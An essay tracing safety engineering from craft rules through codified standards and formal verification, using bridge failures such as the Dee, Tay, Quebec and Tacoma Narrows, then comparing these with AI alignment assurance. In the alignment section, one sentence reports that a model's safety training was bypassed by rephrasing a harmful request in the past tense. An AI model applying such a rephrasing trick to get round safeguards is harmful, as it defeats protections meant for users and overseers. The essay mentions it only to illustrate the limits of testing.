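# How Safety Engineering Moved from Craft to Formal Methods, and What That Suggests for AI Alignment

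## Craft rules, written standards and formal proof

Safety engineering is the work of keeping bridges, trains, aircraft and other systems from injuring people. Many of its fields began as crafts, in which builders and mechanics copied what had lasted, changed it a little, and learned from what broke. Several fields later added calculation, written requirements that designers had to meet and, in a few places, mathematical proof. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. The field is young, and its practitioners still rely mostly on trial and observation. Whether it could change in a similar way depends partly on how the older fields did so.

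In bridge building, both the evidence that a design is safe and the set of people entitled to ask for it have changed. A medieval builder could measure a bridge that had stood for a century, build another with the same proportions, and point to the old one as evidence that the new one would stand. A bridge engineer today must justify the design before construction starts by listing the loads, calculating the forces in each part, and comparing the results with limits that the profession has agreed on. The new bridge may resemble no earlier one, but a second engineer can check the work.

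### Craft, calculation and standards

Craft practice is design by experience, precedent, rules of thumb and trial, without a theory that predicts failure. Its rules could be quite exact. *Galileo was Wrong* (Huerta, 2006) describes a late Gothic method for churches in which nearly everything follows from the span of the choir. Whatever the size of the church, the wall is one tenth of the span thick, and the buttress, the mass of stone that props the wall against the sideways push of the vault, is three tenths of the span deep. A choir 10 metres wide gets a 1-metre wall and 3-metre buttresses. A mason could not use these fractions to work out what load would bring the wall down.

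Engineers who calculate from theory use forces and the strength of materials to work out whether a design will fail. Galileo made the first serious attempt at this in 1638, and used it to attack proportional rules like the masons'. If a builder doubles every dimension of a structure, its weight grows eightfold, but the cross-sections that carry the weight grow only fourfold, so each square centimetre bears twice the load. By this reasoning, a structure scaled up in the same proportions must eventually break.

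Huerta argues that Galileo was right about beams but wrong about masonry. Stone vaults very rarely crush, because the stresses in historical buildings are ten or a hundred times below what the stone can take. Instead, an arch folds and collapses when the line along which the forces travel reaches the edge of the stone in several places and the joints there open like hinges. Whether that line stays inside the stone depends on the shape of the arch and hardly at all on its size, so the masons' fractions worked for both chapels and cathedrals. In Huerta's example, a semicircular arch spanning 18 metres must be about 1 metre thick to stand at all. An engineer who checked only for crushing would add some 80 millimetres to that and approve an arch on the verge of collapse. The customary margin is two or three times the minimum thickness.

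So a craft rule can be reliable, and can even work better than a calculation from the wrong theory. But it has a range of validity, the sizes, materials and conditions for which experience has shown it to hold, and you can't tell from the rule itself where that range ends. Beams and iron frames lay outside the range of the masons' rules, because strength does govern their design. Good theory can show where a rule will stop working before a structure falls down.

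A codified standard is a written set of requirements that a profession, buyer, insurer or state expects designers to meet. Masons copied their rules into manuals for generations, but writing the rules down did not make them a standard without that expectation. The requirements in a standard may still be nothing more than rules of thumb.

French bridge design in the eighteenth century is a good borderline case. Traffic makes the masons' fractions unreliable, because a given load strains a small bridge more than a large one. In 1748 Jean-Rodolphe Perronet produced a rule that allowed for this. According to *Arch bridge design in eighteenth-century France* (2018), he justified it by comparison with more than 200 existing bridges. Engineers used the rule for over a hundred years. It was simple and reliable, and it rested on precedent, so it still counts as craft, though with an unusually large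 sample. If the state had ordered every engineer to follow it, it would have become a codified standard but remained a rule of thumb. Written authority can also preserve bad theory. Galileo had misjudged the forces inside a bending beam, and Huerta notes that some handbooks repeated the error until after 1800, decades after Coulomb had published a complete account of bending.

### Specification, verification and validation

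A specification is a precise statement of what a system must do or never do. One line of a microwave oven's specification might be "The heater shall be off whenever the door switch reads 'open'." Verification is checking that the oven meets that line. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* defines it as proof that a product complies with each "shall" statement, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. An engineer could open the oven door mid-cycle a few hundred times, or search the control program for any path that runs the heater while the switch reads "open".

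Validation is checking that the specification is the right one. For NASA this means showing that the product does its intended job in its intended environment, which for the oven is a kitchen. Grease can jam the switch so that it still reads "closed" after someone opens the door. The heater then runs with a hand inside the oven, even though the program meets its specification. The line in the specification should have been about the door, not the switch, and meeting it would probably have taken a second switch. Checking the program against the original line would not have exposed the mistake. The software engineer Barry Boehm gave the distinction its usual short form in 1984, which *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats: "am I building the right product?" for validation and "am I building the product right?" for verification.

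Validation is harder to make rigorous than verification. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), first drafted for NASA in the 1990s, describes verification as relatively objective if the documents are precise enough, but validation as "extremely subjective" because somebody has to judge how well a system serves a real need. In a reply to a reader, the author adds that most software-related accidents result from a failure to validate.

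Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report something similar about aviation in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drawing on long careers in assuring critical systems. By their account, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to an earlier stage, when engineers must establish that the safety requirements deal with every hazard. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Flight-control software called MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading, and the requirements had not dealt with the chance that the sensor would be wrong, which is the same kind of mistake as the oven's jammed switch.

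Some software has no detailed specification to check against. *The difference between verification and validation* gives the example of climate models, which scientists build by repeated refinement, so no document states in advance what the finished program must do. Modellers can still use many of the same checking tools, but without a fixed specification they cannot call the checking complete.

### Formal methods

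A formal method describes a system in mathematics and then proves, or exhaustively checks, properties of that description. Testing gives partial evidence because it samples a system's behaviour. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a formal method can cover every state the system can enter. The main techniques are model checking and theorem proving, and the oven is a small enough system to show how each works.

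For model checking, an engineer reduces the oven's controller to three yes-or-no facts: whether the switch reads "open", whether any time is left on the timer, and whether the heater is on. These give eight combinations. The checking program starts from an idle oven with the door shut, follows every event that could happen next (someone sets the timer, presses start or stop, or opens or closes the door, or the timer runs out), and records each combination it reaches. If the controller is sound, the program reaches five of the eight, and in none of them is the heater on while the switch reads "open". Suppose a programmer then adds a "plus 30 seconds" button that starts the heater directly, and forgets to make it check the switch first. The program now reaches a sixth combination, in which the heater is on while the switch reads "open", and it can list the button presses that led there. A tester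 who never pressed that button with the door open would have missed the fault.

Theorem proving reaches the same conclusion by argument. An engineer shows that the property holds when the oven is idle, and then, for each kind of event, that if the property held before the event, it still holds afterwards. Opening the door turns the heater off, and pressing start does nothing unless the switch reads "closed", so the property still holds after either event. Once the engineer has covered every kind of event, the property is proved to hold forever, however many seconds the timer can count. Theorem provers can therefore handle systems with infinitely many states, though they usually need an expert to guide them. Model checkers run automatically but struggle with large systems, because each additional yes-or-no fact doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such facts give more than a billion.

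Neither technique helps with the greasy switch, because the mathematical description includes the switch reading but not the door itself. The oven can still burn someone even if the proof is correct.

People who call a field "formalised" may mean that its practice is written into a standard or that its designs have been proved correct mathematically. "Codified" and "proved" are safer words, because evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Civil aircraft software is heavily codified, yet Bloomfield and Rushby describe its verification as mainly code review, testing and static analysis (automatic inspection of a program's text without running it), with very little formal proof. A university group may prove a program correct when no regulator has asked for it. Railways have some of both. ter Beek and colleagues report that industry consortia and standards bodies have encouraged engineers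 to align formal models with the European railway standards EN 50128, EN 50129 and EN 50716.

### AI alignment

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no designer in the sense that the oven does. Developers set up a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, feed it very large amounts of data, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers whenever the output falls short of a training objective. Nobody writes the instructions the model ends up following or chooses a particular number to satisfy a "shall" statement. The objective is also only a stand-in for what developers want. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer may train a model to predict the next word of a text while wanting a product that is accurate and helpful, and those aims only partly coincide. It defines alignment as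 a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and adds that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In the terms used for the oven, part of the problem is validation, because people have to settle what the right behaviour would be before anyone can check for it.

Developers find out how a trained model behaves mostly by giving it questions and tasks, some designed to provoke bad behaviour, and looking at what comes out. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such tests do not reliably predict behaviour after release. For example, researchers have got past a model's safety training by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense. The same paper adds that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, whereas computer scientists cannot yet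 give robust, quantifiable assurance that an AI system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour. The reason, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, is that showing an implementation meets its specification depends largely on understanding how it works in every circumstance, which is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. The developer of a general-purpose model also cannot know all the products it will go into, and so cannot list the hazards. This makes it hard even to write a good safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

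### Why bridges, signalling and avionics

Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher, has given a general account of how engineering disciplines emerge from craft, but fields differ in what they have to be rigorous about. Bridge engineers have to be rigorous about physical margins. Steel that is slightly weaker than expected usually makes a bridge only slightly weaker, so engineers can allow for much of what they don't know by using a factor of safety, the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the load it is expected to bear. Masons who doubled the minimum thickness of an arch were adding the same kind of margin through geometry.

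Railway signalling has no such margin. A signal either lets a train onto a route that conflicts with another train's or it does not, and making the equipment twice as strong does not change the logic. Signal engineers rely instead on interlocking, a mechanism or program that stops anyone from setting signals and points (the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) in conflicting ways. Because signals and points have a limited number of positions, someone can in principle check all the combinations, as with the oven.

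Avionics, the electronics and software that help fly an aircraft, has the same all-or-nothing logic, but its programs are usually far too large to check that way. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the acceptable rate for a dangerous failure may be so low that nobody should expect even one in the whole service life of every aircraft of the type. Testing cannot show that software meets this target, because no test programme flies for as long as the fleet will. The authorities therefore have to decide whether the software may carry passengers before anyone has measured how often it fails. AI developers have the same difficulty, but without the written specification that avionics engineers start from.

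## How bridge design acquired calculated safety margins

### Proof loads and iron girders

When British engineers of the 1840s built a new kind of bridge, they often had no better way to show it was safe than to put a heavy weight on it, a test called a proof load. As Velez writes in *Design Complacency* (2013), they seldom knew how a bridge would perform until it was complete. If it didn't sag or buckle, they counted it a success and copied its details elsewhere. A proof load shows that a bridge carried a known weight on the day of the test, but not how the iron will behave after several thousand trains or after somebody adds weight to the deck.

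Cast iron had earned its good record at the time in arches. The first iron bridge, built over the Severn at Coalbrookdale in 1779, copied the masonry arch. The load on an arch squeezes every part of it, and cast iron is very strong when squeezed. According to Pole in *Life of Robert Stephenson*, railway bridges needed a level deck, headroom underneath, quick construction on doubtful foundations, and enough stiffness for a heavy locomotive at speed. Robert Stephenson, one of the leading railway engineers of the day, estimated that the United Kingdom had built at least 25,000 bridges for its railways by 1856. Suspension bridges were too unsteady for trains, and iron arches were heavy and took up headroom, so engineers went back to the straight beam, or girder.

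A loaded beam sags, which squeezes its top and stretches its bottom. Cast iron resists stretching poorly, and according to Pole, large castings almost always contained hidden flaws. The girder therefore loaded cast iron in the way it was least suited to bear, and the record of the arches did not show whether the girder was safe.

Thomas Tredgold published rules for iron beams in 1822, based on the assumption that iron, within its elastic limit, resists stretching and squeezing equally. Eaton Hodgkinson instead began by asking how the two resistances were related, as Webster explains in *On Mr. Hodgkinson's experiments on Cast Iron Girders*. He then put far more metal in the bottom flange, the flat strip along a girder's lower edge, than in the top one. This made girders stronger and cheaper. But according to Velez, the equation Stephenson used for breaking loads came from tests that placed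 the load at the centre of girders much shorter than the ones he was about to build.

### The Dee Bridge

Stephenson first planned to carry the Chester and Holyhead Railway over the River Dee on five brick arches. He doubted the foundations and changed the design to three iron spans of 98 feet each. Nobody could cast a sound girder of that length in one piece, so workers bolted three castings end to end to make each girder.

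Stephenson added wrought-iron bars to strengthen the weak bottom flange, because wrought iron stretches well without breaking. The bars ran along the bottom of the girder in the middle of the span, then sloped up towards the ends, where bolts held them about four feet above the girder's top edge. Engineers called the combination a trussed girder. The first one, dating from about 1839, spanned 60 feet. The Dee spans were nearly 10 feet longer than those of any other trussed girder then in existence.

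UNC Charlotte's *Bridge Failure Cases* gives the bridge a factor of safety of 1.5. Velez applies that figure to the cast iron alone and adds that the bars were supposed to raise it, though Stephenson could not calculate by how much. The usual practice was more cautious. Henry Robertson, engineer of the railway company whose trains used the bridge, told the inquest that the established rule was to load a girder to no more than a third or a quarter of its breaking weight, a factor of safety of three or four. Grace's Guide's *Dee Railway Bridge* reprints his evidence.

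The bridge easily passed its proof load test, in which three coupled trains weighing about 90 tons crossed it. A government inspector approved it in October 1846, and traffic ran for more than six months. Painters under the bridge measured sags of three to five inches as trains went over, but Stephenson and his staff apparently never heard about this. On 24 May 1847 Stephenson inspected the bridge and saw nothing wrong. Sparks from an engine had recently burned down a bridge on another line, so he had workers spread five inches of broken stone over the timber deck that afternoon. Pole puts the weight of this ballast at about 18 tons.

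The next train to cross broke a girder in the third span. The driver felt the rails sinking, opened the throttle fully and got his engine to the far side, but the carriages fell 36 feet into the river. Five people died. The driver took his engine back across the bridge on the other track, which was still standing, to stop other trains from crossing.

Stephenson told the inquest that the girder had been strong enough and that a derailed tender, the wagon behind the engine, had struck it sideways. Other well-known engineers supported him. But the driver had felt the bridge sink first, and a witness had seen a crack open from the bottom of the girder while the tender was above it. The jury rejected Stephenson's explanation, returned a verdict of accidental death, and added that more than a hundred similar bridges were unsafe.

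Engineers still disagree about what broke the girder. James Walker and Captain John Simmons, who investigated for the government, found that neither the girder nor the bars were strong enough alone. Together they would have been, but making them share the load was very difficult. Pole thought the bars did harm, because under a heavy load they pulled the ends of the girder inwards from four feet above it and crushed the top flange. UNC Charlotte follows the engineer Henry Petroski, who thinks the top flange buckled sideways. Peter Lewis and Colin Gagg, whose 2004 study Velez summarises, blame metal fatigue, the growth of cracks under repeated loads too small to break the metal at once. They bent a plastic model of the girder under polarised light and found that stress was concentrated at the sharp corners of a decorative moulding near the flange.

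These accounts differ on where the break began. The witness reported a crack at the bottom, which supports Lewis and Gagg, though he was standing some 700 yards away. Robertson had seen metal bulging at the top, which supports Pole. In all of these accounts, the bars did not supply the strength Stephenson was counting on.

Robertson's arithmetic shows how much the calculations of his day left out. He took a third of the breaking weight as safe, which allowed the two girders under a track to carry the equivalent of 37 tons hung at mid-span. The deck and a locomotive alone came to nearly 42 tons. The ballast, which he put at 25 tons rather than 18, added the equivalent of another 12½, for a total of about 54. By this reckoning, every heavy train since the opening had overloaded the bridge. Yet 54 tons is less than half of the roughly 112 tons that should have broken the pair. Robertson attributed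 the difference to vibration, the pounding of the engine and uneven sharing of the load between the girders, none of which he could calculate accurately.

### The Royal Commission of 1847–49

A month after the collapse, Edward Strutt, who headed the Railway Commissioners, gave the House of Commons the government's view that engineers understood cast iron under a steady load but not under a heavy, fast one, as Hansard records. He announced that a commission of scientists and engineers would run experiments, and that railway companies should meanwhile prop any doubtful bridge and slow their trains over it. The Railway Commissioners also disclaimed responsibility for the strength of bridges their inspectors had passed, because the inspectors saw only the surface and had no proper control over the design. Many companies followed Strutt's advice. Thorpe, in *An early railway disaster in the parliamentary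 papers*, notes that the railway bridge over the Ouse at York still has the pockets that held its emergency props.

Hodgkinson sat on the Royal Commission, which reported in 1849 (Pole dates the report to July 1848). His experiments gave the commission formulas for how far cast iron stretches or shortens under a given load. Each formula has a squared term, so the change in length is not proportional to the load. This term is several times larger for stretching than for shortening, so Tredgold's assumption that iron stretches and shortens equally became less accurate as the load rose.

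The tests most relevant to the Dee bridge measured the effect of repeated loading. Fairbairn, in *Experiments to Determine the Effect of Impact, Vibratory Action, and Long-Continued Changes*, describes how two army officers used steam-driven cams to bend and release iron bars repeatedly. When each bend was as deep as one produced by a third of the breaking load, most cast-iron bars survived. Several took 10,000 bends without losing strength and one took 100,000, though another broke after 51,538. When the bends matched half the breaking load, three bars broke after 490, 617 and 900 bends. At twenty trains a day, a girder would bend 900 times in about six weeks. A girder could pass a proof test at half its breaking load and fail soon afterwards under loads no heavier than the test load.

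The Commission recommended that the greatest load on a bridge never exceed a sixth of the weight that would break it. In the experiments, the limit of safe loading had been about a third of the breaking weight, but the Commission judged that moving loads required a larger margin.

### Brunel's objection to rules

Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the engineer of the Great Western Railway, told the Commission that it should not make rules. He disliked cast iron himself, and wrote about a year later that he never used it if he could help it, but he objected to authorities imposing rules. He wrote that laying down "conditions to be observed" in building bridges would "embarrass and shackle the progress of improvement tomorrow" by turning the errors of the day into law. He expected that even leading engineers would give up trying to improve on the rules, because they had no time to keep fighting them.

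The Commission largely agreed with Brunel. Stephenson had given it a similar warning, and it concluded that legislation on the forms and proportions of iron bridges would be "highly inexpedient". Its one-sixth rule was only a recommendation, and set a ratio of load to strength without prescribing a shape or material. Wrought-iron girders, on which the Commission had felt unable to give an opinion, became universal within a few years. The 1850s were therefore not much of a test of Brunel's fear.

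The history of steel in Britain supports Brunel's argument that fixed rules would hold back improvements in bridge design. Until 1877 the Board of Trade, the ministry that oversaw railways, restricted the use of steel in British structures, and the country's first great steel bridge, over the Forth, opened only in 1890. The officials had a reason, since early steel varied unpredictably in strength, but they kept the restriction after some of that uncertainty had been resolved.

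He also warned that "incompetent men might commit the grossest blunder provided they followed the rules". Fairbairn later showed how this could happen under the Board of Trade's rule, in force by 1864, that no part of a wrought-iron railway bridge should bear more than 5 tons per square inch. When Fairbairn asked where the number came from, the Board restated it. The rule made no distinction between stretching and squeezing, although thin wrought iron buckles when squeezed. It was also unclear whether the load included the bridge's own weight. Fairbairn warned that a designer who put too little metal in the top of a girder could end up with one that gave way at little more than half the intended load.

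Builders had also blundered in the years without a rule. According to Fairbairn, after the first wrought-iron bridges succeeded, contractors who bid by weight put up many others with no regard to the principles behind them. Some were close to breaking at little more than double their permanent load. Brunel trusted competition and public opinion to prevent such mistakes, calling their control "severe and unerring", and praised both England and America for having no official rules. Yet *Bridge Disasters in America* reports that at least forty bridges fell in the United States every year, and that no system of public inspection had found the defects in advance.

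Fairbairn believed that Brunel was willing to load wrought iron to a third or even two-fifths of its breaking strength. He tested such loads on a 20-foot wrought-iron girder, using a water wheel to lift a weight off it and lower it again, day and night. At a quarter of the breaking load and then slightly more, the girder took a million changes of load without visible harm. At two-fifths it broke after another 5,175. He repaired it, and it took over three million more changes at a quarter. At a third it broke after 313,000, which Fairbairn calculated as about eight years at a hundred a day. A new girder might have lasted longer, since this one had already been heavily used. Even so, the experiment found a danger that one of the best engineers in the country seems to have missed. It also gave some support to the Board's limit of 5 tons per square inch, because a quarter of the breaking load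 put 4.6 tons per square inch on the stretched flange.

Finally, Brunel argued that nobody can foresee better materials. He suggested that future founders might make cast iron as trustworthy as wrought iron, or more so, and that any rule against it would then mislead. Better materials did come, but cast iron stayed brittle, and engineers replaced it with wrought iron and then steel. In hindsight, a ban on new cast-iron girders in 1849 would have done very little harm. Without one, British railways went on using them. At Inverythan in Scotland in 1882, a cast-iron girder with a hidden flaw broke under a train and killed five people. The railways started replacing their cast-iron bridges in large numbers only after another girder broke at Norwood Junction in London in 1891.

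The record suggests that a rule's effect on design depends on the kind of rule. A required ratio of load to strength left designers free to change shapes and materials. A stress limit with no stated basis was easy to misuse, and restrictions on a whole material delayed the switch to a better one.

### Wind, weight and independent checking

A calculated safety margin covers only the loads included in the calculation. Open University's *Early disasters* records that on 28 December 1879 the bridge over the Tay in Scotland, then the longest in the world, fell in a gale while a passenger train was crossing. Everyone on the train died. The designer, Thomas Bouch, told the inquiry that he had made no special allowance for wind. The inquiry heard evidence on wind pressure from the Astronomer Royal, George Airy, and the physicist George Stokes, and on wind records from meteorologists. It also found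 faults unrelated to wind calculations, including poor workmanship and poor maintenance. The cast-iron lugs that anchored the bracing were in tension, as the bottom flanges of the Dee bridge had been.

The lack of a standard wind pressure does not fully explain why the Tay Bridge fell, but the Board of Trade set one after the collapse. Engineers now had to design railway bridges for a wind pressure of 56 pounds per square foot, and the designers of the Forth Bridge did so.

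The engineers of the Quebec Bridge, which was to cross the St Lawrence River with the longest span in the world, underestimated a more basic quantity, the dead load. This is the weight of the structure itself, and on a very long bridge it makes up most of what the steel has to carry. In 1900 the consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet. According to UNC Charlotte, nobody then recalculated the stresses. The designers had assumed that one of the arms anchoring the bridge to the shore would weigh 13.3 million pounds, but it weighed 17.3 million, 30 per cent more. Other parts were 18 to 20 per cent heavier than assumed.

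By the time anyone noticed the error, the steelworks had made much of the steel and workers had put up a good deal of it. Cooper accepted the extra stress. He had already permitted higher stresses than any in past practice, so the error used up a thin safety margin.

An independent engineer might have caught either problem. Collingwood Schreiber, chief engineer of the Canadian government's railway department, had proposed hiring one to check Cooper's work. Cooper refused: "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." Schreiber yielded, and government approval became a formality. The department's bridge engineer questioned the high stresses, but the department accepted them because of Cooper's reputation.

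In the summer of 1907 the most heavily compressed members near one of the piers began to bend. On one of them the bend grew from three-quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches in under two weeks. Engineers argued over whether the bend had been there before the steel left the factory. Cooper's inspector went to New York to consult him, and on 29 August Cooper telegraphed the contractor's office to add no more load to the bridge. Nobody there passed the order on to the site, where work had already resumed. The contractor's engineers met that afternoon and decided to wait until morning. The bridge fell at 5:30 p.m. Of the 86 workers on it, 11 survived.

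Each bending member consisted of four steel ribs held together by a lattice of smaller bars. After the collapse, investigators tested one-third-scale models. The rivets in the lattice sheared, and the models buckled immediately. Cooper had required tests of the parts in tension but not of these members because, he said, no machine could test them.

The Royal Commission that investigated blamed the design and the judgement of those in charge. It also concluded that engineers did not know enough about steel columns to design such a bridge economically. They could build a safe one, but they would have to use considerably more metal than they might have needed with better knowledge. The second Quebec Bridge weighed two and a half times as much as the first, and its critical compression member had more than twice the cross-section.

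### What a factor of safety leaves out

The extra metal at Quebec allowed for what engineers did not know, as every factor of safety does. Engineers divided the strength of the material by the factor and kept the stress from the expected load below the result. They had to choose the factor by judgement, and good engineers chose very different values. Stephenson's team designed its tubular bridges in Wales to bear six times the heaviest load, then raised the figure to eight. Fairbairn says that some engineers wanted ten, while Brunel's practice amounts to two and a half or three. The choice also depended on the material. Chest of Books' *Bearing Strength*, an older engineering text, advises loading a hard steel with little give to a smaller fraction of its strength than a soft one, which bends before it breaks.

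A single factor of safety is limited because it compares two averages. If a bridge member can bear 1,800 tonnes on average and the greatest load in its lifetime averages 1,000 tonnes, the factor of safety is 1.8. But individual members vary in strength, and some bridges carry heavier traffic than others. A member fails if its greatest load exceeds its strength, and the chance of that depends on how widely both vary.

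The reliability index, written β (beta), takes the variation into account:

β = (mean strength − mean load) ÷ √(strength variance + load variance)

The numerator is the average margin, here 800 tonnes. The denominator is the standard deviation of the margin, which measures how far the margin typically strays from its average. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and if strength and load vary independently, the variance of the margin is the sum of their variances. So β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero, the point of failure. If strength and load both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, each value of β corresponds to a specific probability of failure.

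| | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | Factor of safety | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent steel, predictable traffic | 180 | 120 | 1.8 | 3.7 | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Variable steel, uncertain traffic | 270 | 200 | 1.8 | 2.4 | about 1 in 115 |

In the first row, 180² plus 120² is 46,800, whose square root is about 216, and dividing 800 by 216 gives an index of 3.7. In the second row, the square root is 336 and the index drops to 2.4. The second member is about eighty times as likely to fail, even though both have the same factor of safety.

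Code writers calculate β and turn the results into separate factors for loads and strength, so designers don't usually have to calculate it for each bridge. In load and resistance factor design, the designer multiplies each load by a factor above one, which is larger for less predictable loads. The designer then multiplies the calculated strength by a factor that is usually a little below one. The adjusted strength must be at least as great as the sum of the adjusted loads.

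The main American bridge code comes from the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), founded in 1914. UNC Charlotte counts AASHTO's founding among the results of the Quebec collapse. For the basic strength check, the code multiplies the weight of the structure by 1.25 and the traffic load by 1.75. It multiplies the calculated strength of ordinary reinforced concrete in bending by 0.9. If a member must carry 600 tonnes of structure and 400 of traffic, leaving aside road surfacing and impact, the increased loads are 750 and 700 tonnes, or 1,450 in total. Its calculated strength must then be at least 1,611 tonnes, because the code counts only 90% of it. If the load were 900 tonnes of structure and 100 of traffic, 1,444 tonnes would be enough. The requirement is lower because engineers can predict the weight of concrete better than the weight of future lorries,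 so the code increases the structure's weight by less.

The failure probabilities that go with the reliability index, β, account for ordinary variation in materials and loads, but not for blunders or for hazards left out of the calculation. The anchor arm of the Quebec Bridge was 30 per cent heavier than its designers had assumed, which is more than a load factor of 1.25 would have covered. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. Some of the steel plates joining its members were about half as thick as they should have been. Ten people died at Schoharie Creek in New York State in 1987, when a flood washed away the ground under a bridge pier. Calculating a reliability index for the girders would not have revealed either problem.

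### Where the target comes from

Code writers still have to decide how large β should be. AASHTO's target is 3.5 over a 75-year design life, which means a member has about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failing in that time. The target dates from the first edition of AASHTO's code, published in 1994, and the current edition is the tenth, from 2024. The European standard EN 1990 has used 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary structures.

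The figure of 3.5 came from existing designs, not from a theory of acceptable risk. A team led by the engineer Andrzej Nowak calculated the β that the older design rules had produced in about 200 representative American bridges. The values ranged from about 2 to above 4, depending largely on span and girder spacing. The team chose 3.5 as typical of the designs that engineers considered satisfactory, then adjusted the load and resistance factors until new designs of many sizes had a β close to that value.

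This process, called calibration, resembles what Perronet did in 1748, when he justified his rule by comparing it with more than 200 bridges. Unlike Perronet, Nowak's team could find where the old rules gave too much or too little margin and make the margins more even. But the team still took its standard of "safe enough" from bridges that had stood up and satisfied the people who looked after them. The formal code therefore still relies on craft experience, which limits the range of bridges for which it is valid. The calibration dealt mainly with girder bridges of up to about 200 feet. Engineers designing a suspension bridge ten times as long can use the same method, but they have to find much of their own evidence about loads and strengths.

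## Why bridges kept failing when rules were stretched

When engineers exceed a design rule's range of validity, the conditions in which it is known to work, they usually do so gradually. They build a bridge a little longer or lighter than the last one, and when it stands, it becomes the precedent for the next.

Stretching a rule is dangerous because the rule leaves out effects that were too small to matter in the bridges it was based on. Suppose one such effect uses up 1 per cent of the safety margin in a 100-metre span and grows with the fourth power of the length. It uses up 16 per cent of the margin at 200 metres and 81 per cent at 300 metres. All three bridges stand, so an engineer who looks only at whether bridges stand has more reason to trust the rule after each one. But a 320-metre bridge, only 7 per cent longer than the last, falls down because the effect now exceeds the whole margin.

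### Sibly and Walker's five failures

In 1977 Paul Sibly and his doctoral supervisor, Alastair Walker, published a study of structural accidents. According to Sean Brady, an engineer who investigates failures, they examined 143 accidents and identified a trend in a few famous ones.

| Year | Bridge | Type | Main cause, in Brady's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | Trussed iron girder | Sideways buckling of the girders |
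| 1879 | Tay | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec | Cantilever | Buckling of compressed members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension | Motion driven by the wind |
| about 1970 | Milford Haven, West Gate | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates |

Sibly and Walker argued that the designers had provided the strength that accepted methods called for. They attributed the collapses to the "unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour". A factor that had been of secondary importance in early examples of each type of bridge became decisive as designers built larger ones.

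The failures came 32, 28, 33 and 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker speculated that thirty years might be long enough for a "communication gap" to open between generations of engineers. On this account, the engineers who develop a bridge type know what worried them about it, while their successors inherit the method and a long run of successes but not the reasons for its limits. Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as "a point for discussion" and accepted that it might be coincidence.

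### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a main span of 2,800 feet and a deck only 8 feet deep. The span was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York, which opened in 1931. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the New York bridge. The state's engineer, Clark Eldridge, had designed it with a truss 25 feet deep. The consultant Leon Moisseiff replaced the truss with shallow solid girders, which were cheaper and looked more elegant.

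Moisseiff relied on deflection theory, which accounts for the stiffness a suspension bridge gets from its heavily loaded cables. The theory let engineers use much lighter decks. Griggs (2022) writes that Moisseiff extended the theory far beyond what he or other engineers had done before.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge began to heave in the wind while workers were still building it. On 7 November 1940, in a wind of about 40 miles an hour, it was rising and falling 38 times a minute. Soon after ten in the morning, a band on the north cable slipped at mid-span, and the deck started to twist instead, tilting as much as 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span fell into the water.

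Engineers still disagree about the details, but the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* gives torsional flutter as the main explanation for the collapse. Wind passing the solid girders broke into eddies. The twisting deck changed the airflow around it until the eddies pushed it in the direction it was already moving. Each twist then took in more energy from the wind than the structure could absorb, so the next twist was larger.

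Moisseiff had allowed for wind only as a steady sideways push. *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, 1941), a report to the federal government, found that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that designers usually considered. It concluded that the usual criteria for rigidity under static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". A larger factor of safety against the steady push would not have addressed those dynamic forces.

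Bridgeforum's *Bridge Failure Database* lists the cause of the Tacoma Narrows collapse as "limited knowledge". J. K. Finch, a professor at Columbia University, had reached a different conclusion within months of the collapse. He reviewed more than a century of suspension bridges that wind had damaged or destroyed, and wrote that the difficulties "were not new--they had simply been forgotten". John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied those failures and added stiffening trusses and diagonal stays in response. Later designers gradually dropped both, even though several new suspension bridges of the 1930s gave further warning by moving in the wind.

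Finch was right that the phenomenon was old, but forgetting doesn't fully explain the failure. Ammann and colleagues wrote that engineers had not realised that forces known to wreck short, light bridges could affect one as large as Tacoma. It had been reasonable to assume large bridges were safe from these forces while they were also heavy and stiff, because their weight and stiffness protected them. Moisseiff's design removed both while keeping the size.

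The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has trusses 33 feet deep and open grates in the deck to let wind through. Wind-tunnel tests on models became common, and engineers now make suspension bridges streamlined, stiff against twisting, or both. They still use deflection theory, but they check aerodynamic stability separately.

### Box girders

A steel box girder is a long hollow beam welded together from thin plates. A thin plate squeezed along its length can buckle, or bow outwards, well before the steel itself gives way. The load it can bear before buckling depends on how flat it is and on the stresses that welding has left in it.

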